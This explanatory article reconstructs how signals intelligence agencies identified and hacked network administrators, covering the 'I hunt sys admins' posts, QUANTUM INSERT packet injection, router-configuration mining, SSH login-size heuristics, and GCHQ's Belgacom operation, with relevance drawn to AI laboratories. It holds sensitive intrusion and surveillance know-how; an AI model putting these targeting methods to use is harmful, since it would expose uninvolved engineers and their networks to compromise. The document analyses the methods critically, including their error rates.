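# How signals intelligence agencies target system administrators and engineers, and what it means for AI laboratories

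## Why would a spy agency hack the person who runs a network?

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence that a state gathers by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The National Security Agency (NSA) does this work for the United States, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) for Britain and the Communications Security Establishment for Canada. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents from these agencies. Some describe how analysts identified people who ran computer networks, looked for their personal accounts on services such as Facebook or LinkedIn, and hacked their computers to get into those networks. Most of these people were engineers at telephone and internet companies, and the agencies suspected none of them of wrongdoing. Companies that train AI models also rely on engineers with wide access to valuable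 machines, so the reasoning in the documents is relevant to them too.

The clearest statement of that reasoning is in a set of posts written for NSA colleagues in December 2012 on a discussion board on the agency's classified servers. The best known is titled "I hunt sys admins" (system administrators). The Intercept, the news site that published the posts in March 2014, withheld the author's name but described a network specialist in the NSA's Signals Intelligence Directorate who had earlier worked as a private contractor. The posts are chatty and full of hacker slang, which makes them unusually frank about motive, but they are one practitioner's account of a working method and not necessarily agency policy.

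"Administrator" here means anyone whose job gives them control over a network or its machines, including network, operations and infrastructure engineers. At an internet provider, the most important machines are the large routers that pass traffic between networks. In part 5 of the series, the specialist listed what an intruder could do with one: add a username and password to get back in at any time, change the routes that traffic takes, record whatever passes through, weaken the encryption of private links, or replace the operating system with a doctored copy. An administrator already has the same power, and needs much of it to do the job.

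### What an agency can see without hacking anyone

Most SIGINT starts with passive collection, which means copying traffic as it crosses cables or satellite links, without touching the target's machine. *Attacking Tor* (2013), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, explains that the NSA gets much of its view of the internet through partnerships with American telecommunications companies. The agency also has eavesdropping bases abroad, including Menwith Hill in England and Misawa in Japan. To find one person's traffic in what has been collected, an analyst uses a selector, which is an identifier such as a webmail address, an account name or a cookie (a label that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it next time).

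Passive collection has two obvious gaps. Traffic that never crosses a tapped link does not show up at all, and encryption hides the contents of much of the traffic that does. (Even then the copy shows which addresses were in contact, when, and how much data went each way.)

Hacking gets round both. The agencies call it computer network exploitation (CNE), which means breaking into computers to collect intelligence. The hackers leave behind an implant, covert software that keeps their access open and takes data. An implant on a laptop can read a message before the laptop encrypts it. The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware* (2014) described NSA add-ons that logged keystrokes, gathered passwords and copied files from USB drives. It also reported that the number of implants grew from 100 to 150 in 2004 to tens of thousands within six to eight years.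 Der Spiegel had likened the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), to plumbers who come when normal access to a target is blocked. EFF, an American digital rights group, pointed out that this made hacking sound like a last resort, which was hard to reconcile with so many implants.

QUANTUM INSERT is one way to put an implant on a chosen person's computer, and the NSA had used it since 2005. The Dutch security company Fox-IT reproduced the attack on its own machines and described it in *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015). A sensor on a tapped link detects a web request containing the target's selector, an identifier that is typically a cookie. The sensor sends the connection's details (the addresses and port numbers at both ends, and the sequence numbers that keep the data in order) to a second machine, called the "shooter", which forges a reply that appears to come from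 the website. The attacker can observe the connection but cannot block the genuine reply, so the forgery must arrive first. If it does, the browser accepts it and ignores the genuine reply. The forgery then directs the browser to an NSA server called a FOXACID server, which looks for a flaw in the browser and uses it to install the implant. The attack requires passive collection in the right place and a shooter near the target, and encrypted web connections can make it much less effective.

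### The argument of "I hunt sys admins"

In the second post in the series, the specialist explains why, starting with the limits of collection. The NSA cannot collect everything all the time, so it has to choose which networks to collect from. When a target starts communicating on a network it hasn't chosen, someone has to manually direct the collection system to it. At this stage, the target is a person the agency is already interested in, such as an extremist, a terrorist or a government official who happens to use that network.

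If this person carries a mobile phone on a foreign network, the NSA may intercept some of the calls and text messages when they cross a link that it taps. From inside the operator's own systems, it could follow which tower the phone is connected to at any moment, and monitor every call and all the data that the phone generates.

The next premise is that attacking the infrastructure directly is often difficult. The specialist lists what an operation generally needs beforehand: the layout of the network, credentials for its devices, knowledge of the rules on who may connect, and a general understanding of how its owners built and configured it. Those rules include access lists, which are router settings that name the internet addresses allowed to connect to the router. The specialist explains in part 3 that a stolen password is not enough to get past an access list. An attacker can forge a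 permitted address as the sender, but the router will send its answers to the real owner of that address, and the attacker will never see them. To log in, the attacker needs control of a machine at a permitted address.

A single administrator knows the network's layout, has the passwords, and works from an address that the router accepts. The specialist does not spell out the last point when making the case for hacking administrators, but it follows from the two posts together. An administrator's computer is useful for the files on it, and it may also be the only place from which a stolen password works. This access is why the specialist calls administrators "a means to an end", a phrase The Intercept quoted, and asks who could be a better target than someone who already holds the "keys to the kingdom". The specialist presents this as routine, explaining that when a target appeared on a new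 network, one of the first goals was often CNE access to the administrators there.

This reasoning is sound but limited. It shows that the administrator is one way in, and it explains why someone in the specialist's position would think of it early. But the post compares the method only with a direct attack on the network's devices, so it doesn't show that the administrator is the best way in.

### What the administrator's computer holds

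The specialist also lists what is worth taking from an administrator "from my point of view". The list starts with network maps on the hard drive, followed by credentials, which come either from text files where the administrator has saved them or from the agency's own keystroke loggers. Next are full customer lists, preferably with the internet addresses the company has assigned to each customer, which would let an analyst connect an address in the traffic with a name.

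Email between a company's administrator and the larger providers that connect the company to the rest of the internet reveals the physical path its traffic takes. If the email mentions particular fibre cables, an NSA specialist will search what the agency's cable-tapping branch already collects. If the company uses small satellite dishes, the specialist will check with the satellite branch. Hacking an administrator can therefore extend passive collection without anyone breaking into a router, because the agency may already be copying the right traffic without knowing which cable to look at.

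### Why a personal account, and why not just send an email?

An analyst needs a selector to use QUANTUM on an administrator. The specialist had little luck finding one in the public registers of internet addresses and domain names, which give a contact for each network. The contact usually had an official email address hosted on the company's own network, which is "generally not a recipe for success in the QUANTUM world". The specialist wanted a personal webmail or Facebook account instead.

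The post gives no reason, but NSA training slides that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 make it fairly plain. QUANTUM required a selector that had been active in the past 14 days and whose traffic had passed a collection site equipped for the attack. When an administrator reads work email on the company's own server, the traffic may never leave the building or cross a tapped cable, but checking Facebook sends a request with a cookie across the public internet. The NSA's version of QUANTUM worked best against Yahoo, Facebook and fixed internet addresses. It could not target Google accounts, but an analyst could arrange to use GCHQ's version, which could target Gmail. One kind of Yahoo cookie was unique to a computer, so an analyst could use it to find the machine as well as its owner.

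QUANTUM also worked against fixed internet addresses, but The Intercept explains that several people can share an address, whereas a webmail or Facebook account belongs to a particular person. Targeting an office's address could reach the receptionist instead of the administrator. The later posts in the series describe how to start from a network and find the right personal account, using traces that administrators leave when they log in to their machines by telnet or SSH, two common tools for remote control.

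The specialist says little about deceptive email, the older alternative, because people had "been getting smarter" about it over the previous five to ten years. A colleague's NSA slide about FOXACID, published in 2014, gives success rates as high as 80 percent for certain QUANTUM missions and under 1 percent for spam. The comparison isn't a fair one, because it sets the best QUANTUM missions against bulk mailings and comes from people who were evidently enthusiastic about the newer tool. The spam figure also doesn't cover messages written carefully for one recipient. Rob Joyce, who then led TAO, gave a public talk in January 2016 titled *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, and the trade magazine Government Technology reported his view that government hackers were more likely to use tailored deceptive email than secret software flaws. The preference for QUANTUM in the 2012 posts therefore reflects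 what one well-equipped agency could do at the time, and the case for targeting administrators does not depend on it.

QUANTUM appears to have reached some targets that other methods could not. *There is More Than One Way to QUANTUM*, an NSA table that became public in 2014, lists 300 QUANTUM INSERT implants in 2010 on targets that were "un-exploitable by any other means". That is few compared with the tens of thousands of implants the agency eventually ran, but these were the hard targets, and a careful administrator who ignores strange emails could well be one of them.

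### When would another way in serve better?

The main rivals to the administrator are a flaw in the network's own equipment, a supplier, and a legal demand to the company.

A flaw in a router can let an attacker in without a password or anyone's involvement. The NSA did attack routers directly. The Intercept described two implants the agency made for them, HAMMERCHANT and HAMMERSTEIN, and the specialist says in part 5 that hacking routers had been "good business" for the NSA and its partners for some time. But an intruder who gets into one router still lacks the map and the other passwords. Undisclosed flaws are also scarce and easy to waste. Joyce said at the same talk that many routes are "easier, less risky" than using them.

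This is a weaker reason to target the administrator than it may appear, because QUANTUM also needs a software flaw, though in a web browser or plug-in instead of a router. Schneier described how TAO kept a library of such flaws and chose among them by the value of the target and the risk of discovery. TAO saved the best flaws for the most important targets and used low-value ones on technically sophisticated people, who were likely to notice an attack. Administrators are technically sophisticated, so an agency that targets them accepts a higher chance of being noticed and perhaps a lower chance of success.

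A supplier can be a better choice than an administrator when the obstacle is encryption. In 2010 the NSA and GCHQ targeted Gemalto, a Dutch company that made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 mobile operators, according to ITPro's *NSA & GCHQ SIM card hack*. They wanted the secret keys that protect calls between a phone and the network, though Gemalto denied losing the keys in the hack. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Intercept, in a comment that Newsweek repeated, that stolen keys allow "bulk, low-risk surveillance", in which an agency can record everything and decrypt what it likes later. No single operator's administrator could offer that. But keys help only with traffic the agency can already record. They would not have solved the problem with the phone in the specialist's example, whose traffic the NSA caught only now and then.

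The agencies also targeted employees of companies that supply network operators, because they too had privileged access. Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ*, a summary of The Intercept's report, describes how the agencies searched the email and Facebook accounts of engineers and other employees at telecommunications companies and SIM card makers to get SIM encryption keys. They were looking for people with access to the core systems of Gemalto, a SIM card maker.

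An agency can also ask the operator for what it wants. If the operator is subject to the agency's own country's laws or has agreed to cooperate, a demand or a partnership is safer and more dependable than hacking, as with the NSA's arrangements with American telecommunications companies. Asking is much less attractive abroad, because the company may refuse, its government may object, and the request reveals whom the agency is interested in. If the target is an official of that government, asking is hopeless. The Next Web (2015) pointed out that stealing Gemalto's keys spared the agencies from having to persuade foreign authorities. Paul Beverly, an executive vice president at Gemalto, said that to the best of his knowledge neither agency had ever asked for the keys, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

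The administrator is therefore the better target when a foreign company will not help, the agency wants lasting access to that company's network, and it does not already collect enough of the network's traffic. The administrator must also be exposed somewhere, such as through a personal account that crosses a tapped link or a file of passwords on an ordinary laptop. This situation is common for an agency whose targets are mostly abroad. Packet Storm's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System*, which carries a Wired report on Joyce's talk, provides some later support for the general point. The reporter wrote that, for attackers like the NSA, network administrators' credentials matter more than those of an organisation's most senior people. But the reporter cited the 2012 posts in support, so this evidence is only partly independent.

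### The five steps

Stripped of the particular tools, the method in the posts has five steps:

1. Identify the administrator of the network that the target uses.
2. Find a personal account or device that belongs to the administrator.
3. Compromise a machine that the administrator uses.
4. Take credentials and network maps from it.
5. Enter the infrastructure.

This sequence is a special case of how intrusions usually go. In his talk, Joyce divided an intrusion into six phases, which Schneier listed in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally (from one machine to others on the same network), and collecting the data and getting it out. Steps 1 and 2 are both reconnaissance. Step 3 covers the next three phases, since an implant provides both the foothold and the tools, and step 5 is the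 lateral movement. This sequence differs from the usual one in that more of the work happens before anyone attacks a computer, and this early work concerns a person's private life online. The specialist thought step 2 was the hardest.

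## How did the agencies work out who ran a network?

An agency that wants to hack a network's administrator usually starts without knowing the administrator's name. It knows which network its target is using, and public registers show which internet addresses belong to that network. The simplest way to identify the administrator is to search the web. The NSA specialist suggested looking for forum posts that an administrator had signed with both a work email address and a private one. But this finds people one at a time, and only those who ask for help in public under their own names. The third and fourth posts in the series describe a way to find administrators in bulk, using traffic that the NSA had already copied.

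The method depends on guessing that whoever logs in to a router runs it, and that a personal account used from the same internet address belongs to the same person. Both guesses are reasonable, but if either is wrong, the agency hacks somebody who has no control over the network.

### Telnet: reading the router's own settings

Telnet doesn't encrypt anything, so anyone who copies a session can read all of it, including passwords. The specialist agreed that nobody should still be using telnet, but wrote that it was "alive and well" as a way of managing machines over the internet.

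The NSA had a tool called DISCOROUTE that picked router configuration files out of intercepted telnet sessions and stored them in a database. A configuration file is text that controls how a router behaves. When an administrator views it over telnet, the router sends it in readable form, so a tap on the line can record it. DISCOROUTE was a working system with other users, and a set of NSA slides lists it among the tools for investigating a target's virtual private network (VPN), a type of encrypted link. Slides about TREASUREMAP, the NSA's program for mapping the whole internet, show that the database also held configuration files taken by hacking, and that TREASUREMAP could sometimes display where people logged in to a router from.

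To demonstrate how a configuration file can lead to a person, the specialist picked a router in Kenya at random and worked through its file:

1. Find the settings for remote logins. The file applied access list 11 to all of them, so only the addresses on that list could log in by telnet.
2. Read access list 11, which had about fifteen entries.
3. Assume that these addresses belong to whoever administers the network, because administrators would let themselves in and keep strangers out.
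4. Search the NSA's records for anyone who had recently logged in to Hotmail, Yahoo, Facebook or a similar service from one of those addresses.

The accounts that come back are a "probable list" of the administrators' personal accounts, and an analyst could then queue them for QUANTUM.

The Kenyan file also contained the router's passwords, in a format so weak that free web pages could reverse it. The NSA therefore lacked only a machine at a permitted address.

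The third step is the weakest, because an access list may include a monitoring server that no person uses, a supplier's support desk, or a gateway that a whole office shares. The specialist did not report running the search in step 4, so the example explains the reasoning but doesn't show how well the method works.

The specialist also assumed that if a router's file was in DISCOROUTE, its administrator must use telnet. This cannot be right for files obtained by hacking, but the mistake barely affects the method, because an access list on a router's remote-login settings normally applies to encrypted logins too. Once the agency has the file, it can run the same search on an administrator who has never used telnet.

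### SSH: judging a login by its size

SSH encrypts the session, so an agency that copies it cannot read the configuration file, the password or the commands. It can still see the addresses, port numbers and byte counts. A port number identifies the service a connection is for, and SSH servers normally use port 22, so an analyst can tell which end is the server. The specialist proposed using the byte count to guess whether the person had logged in.

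When a login fails because of a wrong password, the server has sent a greeting, prompted for a username and password, prompted twice more and closed the connection. These short messages are much the same in every failed session, so the server sends a small and fairly constant amount of data. After a successful login, the server also sends the output of every command, so the total varies a lot but is usually larger.

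The specialist gave colleagues a hypothetical threshold of 1,500 bytes. If the server sent more than that, the login had probably succeeded; otherwise, it had probably failed. The post contains no measurements. An SSH session also begins with an exchange of encryption keys, which adds to the server's total, so a working threshold would probably be higher.

Sorting sessions this way produces two lists of addresses. Those with repeated failed logins on many servers probably belong to people guessing passwords, and the specialist thought the NSA's defensive branch might want to track them. Addresses with successful logins probably belong to administrators, so the next step, as with telnet, is to search for personal accounts in use there.

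But this time the specialist would look only for personal logins close in time to the SSH session. Many networks assign addresses temporarily, through a system called DHCP, so a different person may have the same address the next day. The post does not say how close in time the logins should be.

The analyst can identify an administrator without decrypting the SSH session if the administrator checks Facebook or webmail at about the same time, over a connection that reveals the account. An administrator who uses the recommended tool with a strong password could therefore still be identified. Web encryption has since made connections that reveal the account less common.

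The size rule will misclassify some logins, because a long legal warning in the greeting could push a failed login over the threshold, and a successful login followed by one brief command could fall below it. A larger problem is that a successful SSH login only shows that someone has an account on a machine. Students use SSH to log in to university servers, programmers use it to copy files, and backup programs run over it every night, but none of them runs the machine they connect to. The inference is much better for routers, because few people other than administrators have any reason to log in to one. The post doesn't distinguish between servers and routers, so an analyst would first need to know which addresses were routers. Even then, an intruder using a stolen password would look the same as an administrator.

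### The master list was a proposal

The specialist began the third post with "dream-land", an imagined master list of networks around the world and the personal accounts of their administrators. With it, an analyst who needed access to a new network could look up its administrator and immediately queue the accounts for QUANTUM. The specialist then told colleagues to stop dreaming, because such a list was possible, "at least kinda partially".

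The plan was to combine DISCOROUTE's store of configuration files with ASDF, the metadata that the NSA's passive collection system generated for almost every session it recorded. The agency already kept both in the same computing cloud. A program would extract from every configuration file the public addresses that could log in to each router. It would then search ASDF for account logins from those addresses and build a database matching each network with the probable accounts of its administrators. The SSH method could add networks whose configuration files the NSA had never seen. When one of these networks became a target, the hackers in TAO would query the database, and any match would go straight into the queue for an attack.

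The specialist wrote that all someone would have to do was write this program, so in December 2012 it was still an idea as far as he knew. The Intercept (2014) likewise reported that he "aspired" to create the database. The journalist Peter Maass (2016) interviewed him for *He Was a Hacker for the NSA*, but by then he had left for the cybersecurity industry and would not discuss classified details of the job. Maass described him as an expert in network analysis, one step removed from the people who break into individual computers, so he was proposing a tool for another team to use. Neither the posts nor the interview shows that anyone built it.

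The specialist usually searched for a network's administrator after a target appeared on that network. With a master list, the NSA would have collected administrators' personal accounts in advance, including those of administrators at networks no target had ever used.

### How British and Canadian analysts looked for the operations centre

British and Canadian analysts worked on the same problem more than a year before the NSA posts, and they got as far as a prototype. GCHQ's *Automated NOC Detection* (2011) is a set of 25 slides by the head of GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre and a senior analyst at the equivalent Canadian centre. A network operations centre (NOC) is the office from which a company's engineers monitor and control its network. These engineers can reach much of the company's equipment, and finding their office narrows the search for them from the whole company to a few ranges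 of IP addresses.

The project began with a 2009 challenge to the agencies' network analysts to automate the detection of these centres. GCHQ responded with NOCTURNAL SURGE, which the slides describe as an early prototype. It was the first part of a four-phase plan.

In the first phase, the analysts used configuration files, as in the Kenyan example, but looked for more clues. A router's configuration file often gives the addresses of other machines that help manage it. Some collect its logs, some monitor its condition, and others check the passwords of people who try to log in. The analysts listed seven such services that could help locate an operations centre. NOCTURNAL SURGE covered only the access lists for remote logins, by SSH as well as telnet.

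In March 2011 GCHQ analysts visited their Canadian colleagues to see whether they could model NOCTURNAL SURGE in software called PENTAHO and then build it into OLYMPIA, a Canadian system for searching many intelligence databases together. GCHQ worked through one operator's network at a time, while the Canadians went country by country. The Intercept took PENTAHO to be a Canadian spying tool similar to NOCTURNAL SURGE. Lux Ex Umbra's *CSE and hacking of telecom operations* (2014), a blog post about the slides, raises the possibility that it was the commercial data analysis software of the same name. This is more likely, because the slides list both agencies' use of PENTAHO before the visit as one reason the joint work was possible.

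The second phase was for networks whose full configuration files the agencies did not have. It used metadata recording each connection's two addresses, two port numbers and protocol. GCHQ kept these records in a prototype database called 5-Alive, and the Canadians had one called HYPERION. The analysts' example was SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment. A monitoring station regularly requests status data from many routers, so an address that exchanges SNMP traffic with many routers stands out even if nobody reads the messages.

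In the third phase, the analysts turned to the telnet sessions themselves, which GCHQ collected in a system called TERMINAL SURGE. Much of this traffic was useless, because Yahoo's chat service sometimes used the same port as telnet, and strangers were constantly scanning routers and guessing passwords. The analysts therefore looked for a successful login followed by commands. Because telnet is readable, they could see these directly, without estimating anything from the size of the reply. They also needed only one direction of the traffic, which helped because data often takes different routes in each direction and a tap may catch only one.

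The analysts labelled the machine at the other end of a successful session a network management terminal and guessed that it was in the network operations centre ("in the NOC ?"). An engineer working from home would produce the same evidence.

The fourth phase was bulk port scanning with HACIENDA, a GCHQ system that Kirsch, Grothoff and colleagues (2014) described for the German technology site Heise. A port scan sends a machine the first message of a connection. The machine accepts the connection if a service is running on that port and normally refuses it if not, and neither response requires a password. By 2009 GCHQ had made this a standard tool for use on entire countries, and its slides listed 27 of them. HACIENDA also recorded the text that many services send when a connection opens, which often includes the software version. GCHQ shared the results with the NSA and with its Canadian,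 Australian and New Zealand partners. By 2013 anyone with a single PC and free software could scan nearly the whole internet this way in under an hour.

Scanning was the only phase that involved sending traffic to the network, and it was probably the weakest source of evidence. Many machines outside operations centres run the same services, and a careful company's management machines will not respond to connections from unknown addresses. The analysts acknowledged that scan results needed "additional logic to build up confidence".

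### Merging the results

The analysts wanted to combine all four sources and attach a level of confidence to each result, partly because the sources covered different parts of a network. A tap on an international cable may miss an engineer who logs in to a router across town but pick up a colleague who manages equipment abroad. Their other reason was that some techniques were more reliable than others. An address that appears on twenty routers' access lists and also monitors those routers is a much better candidate than an address with one suggestive open port. The analysts thought the same approach would find the equivalent centres at mobile phone operators.

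In 2011 they were still "looking to develop" this part. The slides include no test on operations centres whose addresses the agencies already knew, the obvious way to measure accuracy. They are good evidence that two agencies put staff time into automating the search, but weak evidence that the automation worked well.

Another Canadian project gives some idea of how much time automation could save. Kirsch and colleagues reported that 24 analysts spent a working day in February 2010 going through scan results and found more than 3,000 computers abroad that the agencies might take over and use to disguise the source of their attacks. Analysts found this work too laborious, so they automated it in OLYMPIA, which could find vulnerable devices in part of a network in less than five minutes. But finding a vulnerable computer is easier than finding an operations centre, because a computer's response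 to a scan largely shows whether it is vulnerable.

### From the office to its staff

According to the slides, once the analysts had the operations centre's addresses, they would "need selectors of NOC Staff" for a QUANTUM INSERT attack. GCHQ had a large store of such selectors. It called a cookie or username that revealed who was online a "target detection identifier". GCHQ's *Target Detection Identifiers* (2009) defines this as an indicator of presence that is unique to a user or machine and stays the same over time. GCHQ had discovered 70 types and estimated that each type took 250 hours of work. A single high-capacity link (10 gigabits per second) could yield about 200 million identifiers a day.

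Some identifiers belonged to an account and others to a computer. One Yahoo cookie identified the user, for example, while a Microsoft cookie called MUID identified the machine. If the target is an engineer, an account cookie could lead the agency to the engineer's home laptop, which may have no network maps on it. A machine cookie from the operations centre leads to a computer there, but several people may share it.

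MUTANT BROTH stored every identifier GCHQ had seen in the previous six months, so an analyst who had just located an operations centre could immediately look up which accounts people had used from its addresses. According to The Intercept (2015), analysts could search from an address to accounts or from an account to addresses. The database gave access to more than 18 billion records for one six-month period in 2007 and 2008. According to the same report, GCHQ used it to find accounts belonging to three engineers at Belgacom, a Belgian telecommunications company, and to look for employees of the SIM card maker Gemalto.

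This part of the method was therefore in use, whatever happened to NOCTURNAL SURGE. LEVITATION, a Canadian program for identifying people who downloaded suspicious documents from file-sharing sites, provides further evidence. Christopher Parsons, a researcher who advised journalists on the Snowden documents, has summarised the slides about it. The Canadian agency received records of 10 to 15 million downloads a day and compared them with a list of about 2,200 web addresses, which left roughly 350 interesting downloads a month. For each one, it checked whether the downloader's internet address had appeared in data collected by allied agencies in the five hours before or after the download. If so, it searched MUTANT BROTH or MARINA, a similar NSA database, for accounts in use at that address.

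LEVITATION used the same reasoning as the SSH post, but with a download instead of a login. It also set the time window, which the NSA specialist had left open, at five hours on either side of the download. That ten-hour window might be tolerable for a home connection with two or three users. In an office, it covers the whole working day, so the filter would remove very few of the administrator's colleagues.

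### How often would this find the wrong person?

None of these documents gives an error rate, but an invented example shows how large it could be. Suppose ten addresses on an access list yield 218 personal accounts in the agency's records, 12 of which belong to administrators. An average of about 22 accounts per address is plausible if some of the addresses are office gateways. The agency then keeps only the accounts that were in use close in time to an administrator's login session. That leaves 7 of the 12 administrators' accounts and 21 of the other 206.

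| Invented example | Administrators' accounts | Other people's accounts | Total | Administrators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts seen at the ten addresses | 12 | 206 | 218 | 5.5% |
| Accounts left after the time filter | 7 | 21 | 28 | 25% |

The filter in this example is good, keeping 58 percent of the administrators' accounts and only 10 percent of the others. But the others outnumbered the administrators by 17 to 1 before filtering, so they still outnumber them by 3 to 1 afterward. If the agency attacked all 28 remaining accounts, 21 would belong to people who are not administrators.

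The agency could repeat the test and keep only accounts that were also in use near a second login on another day. If the filter worked as well the second time, about four administrators and two other people would remain. In practice it would work less well, because the same people tend to pass each time. A stranger who received the administrator's old address would probably drop out, but a colleague behind the same gateway who keeps Facebook open all day would not. The NSA specialist used a time window to exclude such strangers, and it is much less effective at excluding colleagues like this one.

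The British and Canadian analysts also considered shared gateways. Once they had found an operations centre's addresses, their next step included identifying any proxy or address-sharing device among them. Such a device helps the agency because all the staff's web browsing passes through it, but it also mixes the engineers' accounts with everyone else's. GCHQ might have been able to separate them using KARMA POLICE, a database that linked identifiers to the websites people visited. An analyst could have used it to distinguish someone who read router manuals from someone who worked in accounting. The slides on operations centres do not mention this check.

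These errors may not matter much to an agency, because it usually needs only one administrator. It could lose 5 of the 12 in the example and still have enough, and hacking some of the wrong people would be a problem for the agency only if one of them noticed. Someone working through the list by hand could also look up each name before attacking. The specialist's master list would have made such checks less likely, because it sent matches to the attack queue automatically.

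The Intercept pointed out the same risk in 2014, noting that the word "probable" in the posts implied that the NSA could target the wrong person. The posts also describe no check for Americans working on foreign networks, whom the NSA may not deliberately target without prior authorisation. When The Intercept asked how the NSA prevented such mistakes, a spokeswoman said only that the agency's work had to serve a valid foreign intelligence requirement and follow privacy procedures approved by the Attorney General.

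## What happened at Belgacom and at other companies?

The best-documented use of this method is GCHQ's operation against Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, which now trades as Proximus. GCHQ got into the company's network through its engineers' computers. GCHQ's planning slides later became public, and people who had investigated the infection described it to journalists. There is less evidence about the other companies, and for some of them there is little more than a list of names.

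### Why GCHQ wanted Belgacom's routers

*Mobile Networks in My NOC World*, a set of 22 GCHQ slides from 2011 made public in December 2014, describes the aim of the operation, which GCHQ called SOCIALIST. The "ultimate goal" was to hack into Belgacom's core GRX routers. A GRX, or global roaming exchange, is a private network that carries mobile data between a traveller's home operator and the foreign operator that the phone has connected to. GCHQ planned to use these routers for man-in-the-middle attacks on targets who used smartphones abroad, in which it would sit between the phone and the sites it contacted and could read or alter the traffic.

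Belgacom's subsidiary, Belgacom International Carrier Services (BICS), ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs. Philippe Langlois, a mobile network specialist, explained in Der Spiegel's *GCHQ Used Fake LinkedIn Pages to Target Engineers* (2013) why an intelligence agency would want access to such a hub. There were several hundred mobile operators but only about two dozen roaming exchange (GRX) providers, so access to one provider could expose roaming customers of many operators. He thought an agency with this access could read all of a target's internet traffic, track the target's phone or plant spyware on it.

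The NSA specialist's searches usually began with a particular target, but the slides on Belgacom don't name one. They describe the work as building a "greater good" capability for mobile networks and list "Network becomes Target" among the lessons at the end. Belgacom's engineers were of interest because any future target's phone might roam through their routers.

In December 2014, The Intercept reconstructed the operation with the newspapers NRC Handelsblad and De Standaard and found that GCHQ also planned to use its access to break into the links between Belgacom and its international partners. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) raised the possibility that GCHQ also wanted to spy on NATO and the main European Union institutions, which were all Belgacom customers. The slides mention encrypted links from BICS to other telecommunications companies,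 but not NATO or the EU.

### A team for one company

GCHQ's Network Analysis Centre was responsible for developing this capability. Citing a "lack of progress", it sponsored three projects in a format called MyNOC ("My Network Operations Centre"). Besides SOCIALIST, these were WYLEKEY, which targeted the companies that settle bills between mobile operators, and INTERACTION, a study of mobile gateways.

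MyNOC was both a room and a way of working. The room, "A Space", had ten desktops for analysts, ten internet connections that outsiders could not trace to GCHQ, a machine for launching attacks, and terminals for Britain's domestic and foreign intelligence services. The slides list eleven roles in the team. Network analysts came from Cheltenham, Bude and Cyprus, and hackers from Cheltenham and Scarborough. A data miner searched intercepted traffic, while an open-source specialist searched public information. The team also had experts on protocols and on encrypted links. An operations manager kept everyone to the stated objectives and had to make sure the operation was legal.

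A MyNOC project also got priority for collection and for the time of GCHQ's hackers, developers and legal staff. Whereas the NSA specialist's master list was automated, GCHQ assembled a large team to get into one company, which made sense only because that company served so many others.

### How GCHQ chose the engineers

The team wanted people who worked in Belgacom's network operations centre, "in areas related to maintenance or security". The slides give no reason for the interest in security staff, who often have wide access but are also the most likely to notice an intruder.

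Before the main effort began, GCHQ had identified the engineers' range of internet addresses and the gateways through which they reached the web. It had also worked out which of its tapped links gave the best view of this traffic, because QUANTUM INSERT works only if GCHQ can see a request in transit. It then searched MUTANT BROTH, its store of intercepted cookies, for identifiers from those addresses. The Intercept's reconstruction treats NOCTURNAL SURGE, the prototype for finding operations centres, as part of the preparation, but it does not appear in these slides.

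The search showed that Belgacom staff used LinkedIn and Slashdot, a news site popular with people who work in computing. People state their employer and job on LinkedIn, and Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ used such public information to identify a target company's employees. LinkedIn also placed a cookie in the engineer's browser, which gave the agency a selector.

GCHQ did not have a version of QUANTUM INSERT that worked on LinkedIn, so it developed one. The NSA specialist had looked for administrators with accounts on services that the existing tools could attack, but GCHQ started from the services the engineers already used and adapted the tool to them. Staying off Facebook would therefore have done little to protect an engineer.

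To avoid infecting an engineer's home laptop, GCHQ watched for LinkedIn traffic coming from the company's own gateways. A successful attack would then land on a machine inside the engineers' part of the network. The attack depended on the engineer using a personal account at work.

Many other people shared those gateways. GCHQ added what it called "white listing" to the tool for attacks on the proxy, the machine that relayed the staff's web requests. This presumably meant that the shooter would answer only requests carrying a cookie on an approved list. That would have spared most of the office, but it could not correct mistakes in the list. The data miners did some checking for such mistakes, as their tasks included identifying the owners of cookies, identifying laptops and looking at which websites people visited from the gateways.

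According to The Intercept, top-secret documents list three Belgacom engineers as targets. GCHQ confirmed their identities using cookies from Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn, and monitored their browsing before it attacked. The Intercept identified the three men and contacted them before publication, but all declined to comment and asked not to be named.

### The LinkedIn attack and its result

Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ served engineers fake LinkedIn pages that installed malware. The pages reportedly looked normal and took no longer than usual to load, so an engineer would have noticed nothing.

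In a QUANTUM INSERT attack, the attacker only forges the site's reply. GCHQ therefore did not need to invent people on LinkedIn and persuade the engineers to connect with them, though reports of "fake LinkedIn profiles" can give that impression. LinkedIn denied any involvement, telling Der Spiegel that it "would not authorize such activity for any purpose" and that nobody had notified it. The denial is consistent with the technique, because GCHQ only needed to see the traffic on its way to the site.

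The agency called each attempt a "shot", and a 2012 document put the success rate for LinkedIn at more than 50 percent per shot. Someone who visits the site every day gives the attacker many chances, but these are not independent, because every shot will fail if the browser has no flaw that the attacker can use.

According to the slides, by the end of the MyNOC project GCHQ was on six machines in the address range of the engineers and support staff, and two more in Belgacom's DMZ, the part of its network that faces the internet. GCHQ attributed the two DMZ machines to "prep VA work", where "VA" probably stands for vulnerability assessment, or looking for technical weaknesses in exposed machines. If so, GCHQ got in by both routes at the same company, and the staff route put it on more machines and in a better place. This is only mild support for the NSA specialist's argument, because the numbers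 are tiny and the slides don't show how much effort went into each route.

GCHQ had not reached the routers at this stage, but it was "getting close" and controlled machines that had access to them. Its analysts were also researching credentials and using the access they had gained through a few members of staff to identify more engineers and administrators, along with "their specific roles".

### What investigators found

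A GCHQ review of operations between January and March 2011 recorded access "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". By December 2011, in a second round of work, the agency had identified other mobile operators that connected to Belgacom for roaming and hacked links carrying their customers' mobile data. It also obtained data travelling between Belgacom and other operators through encrypted tunnels.

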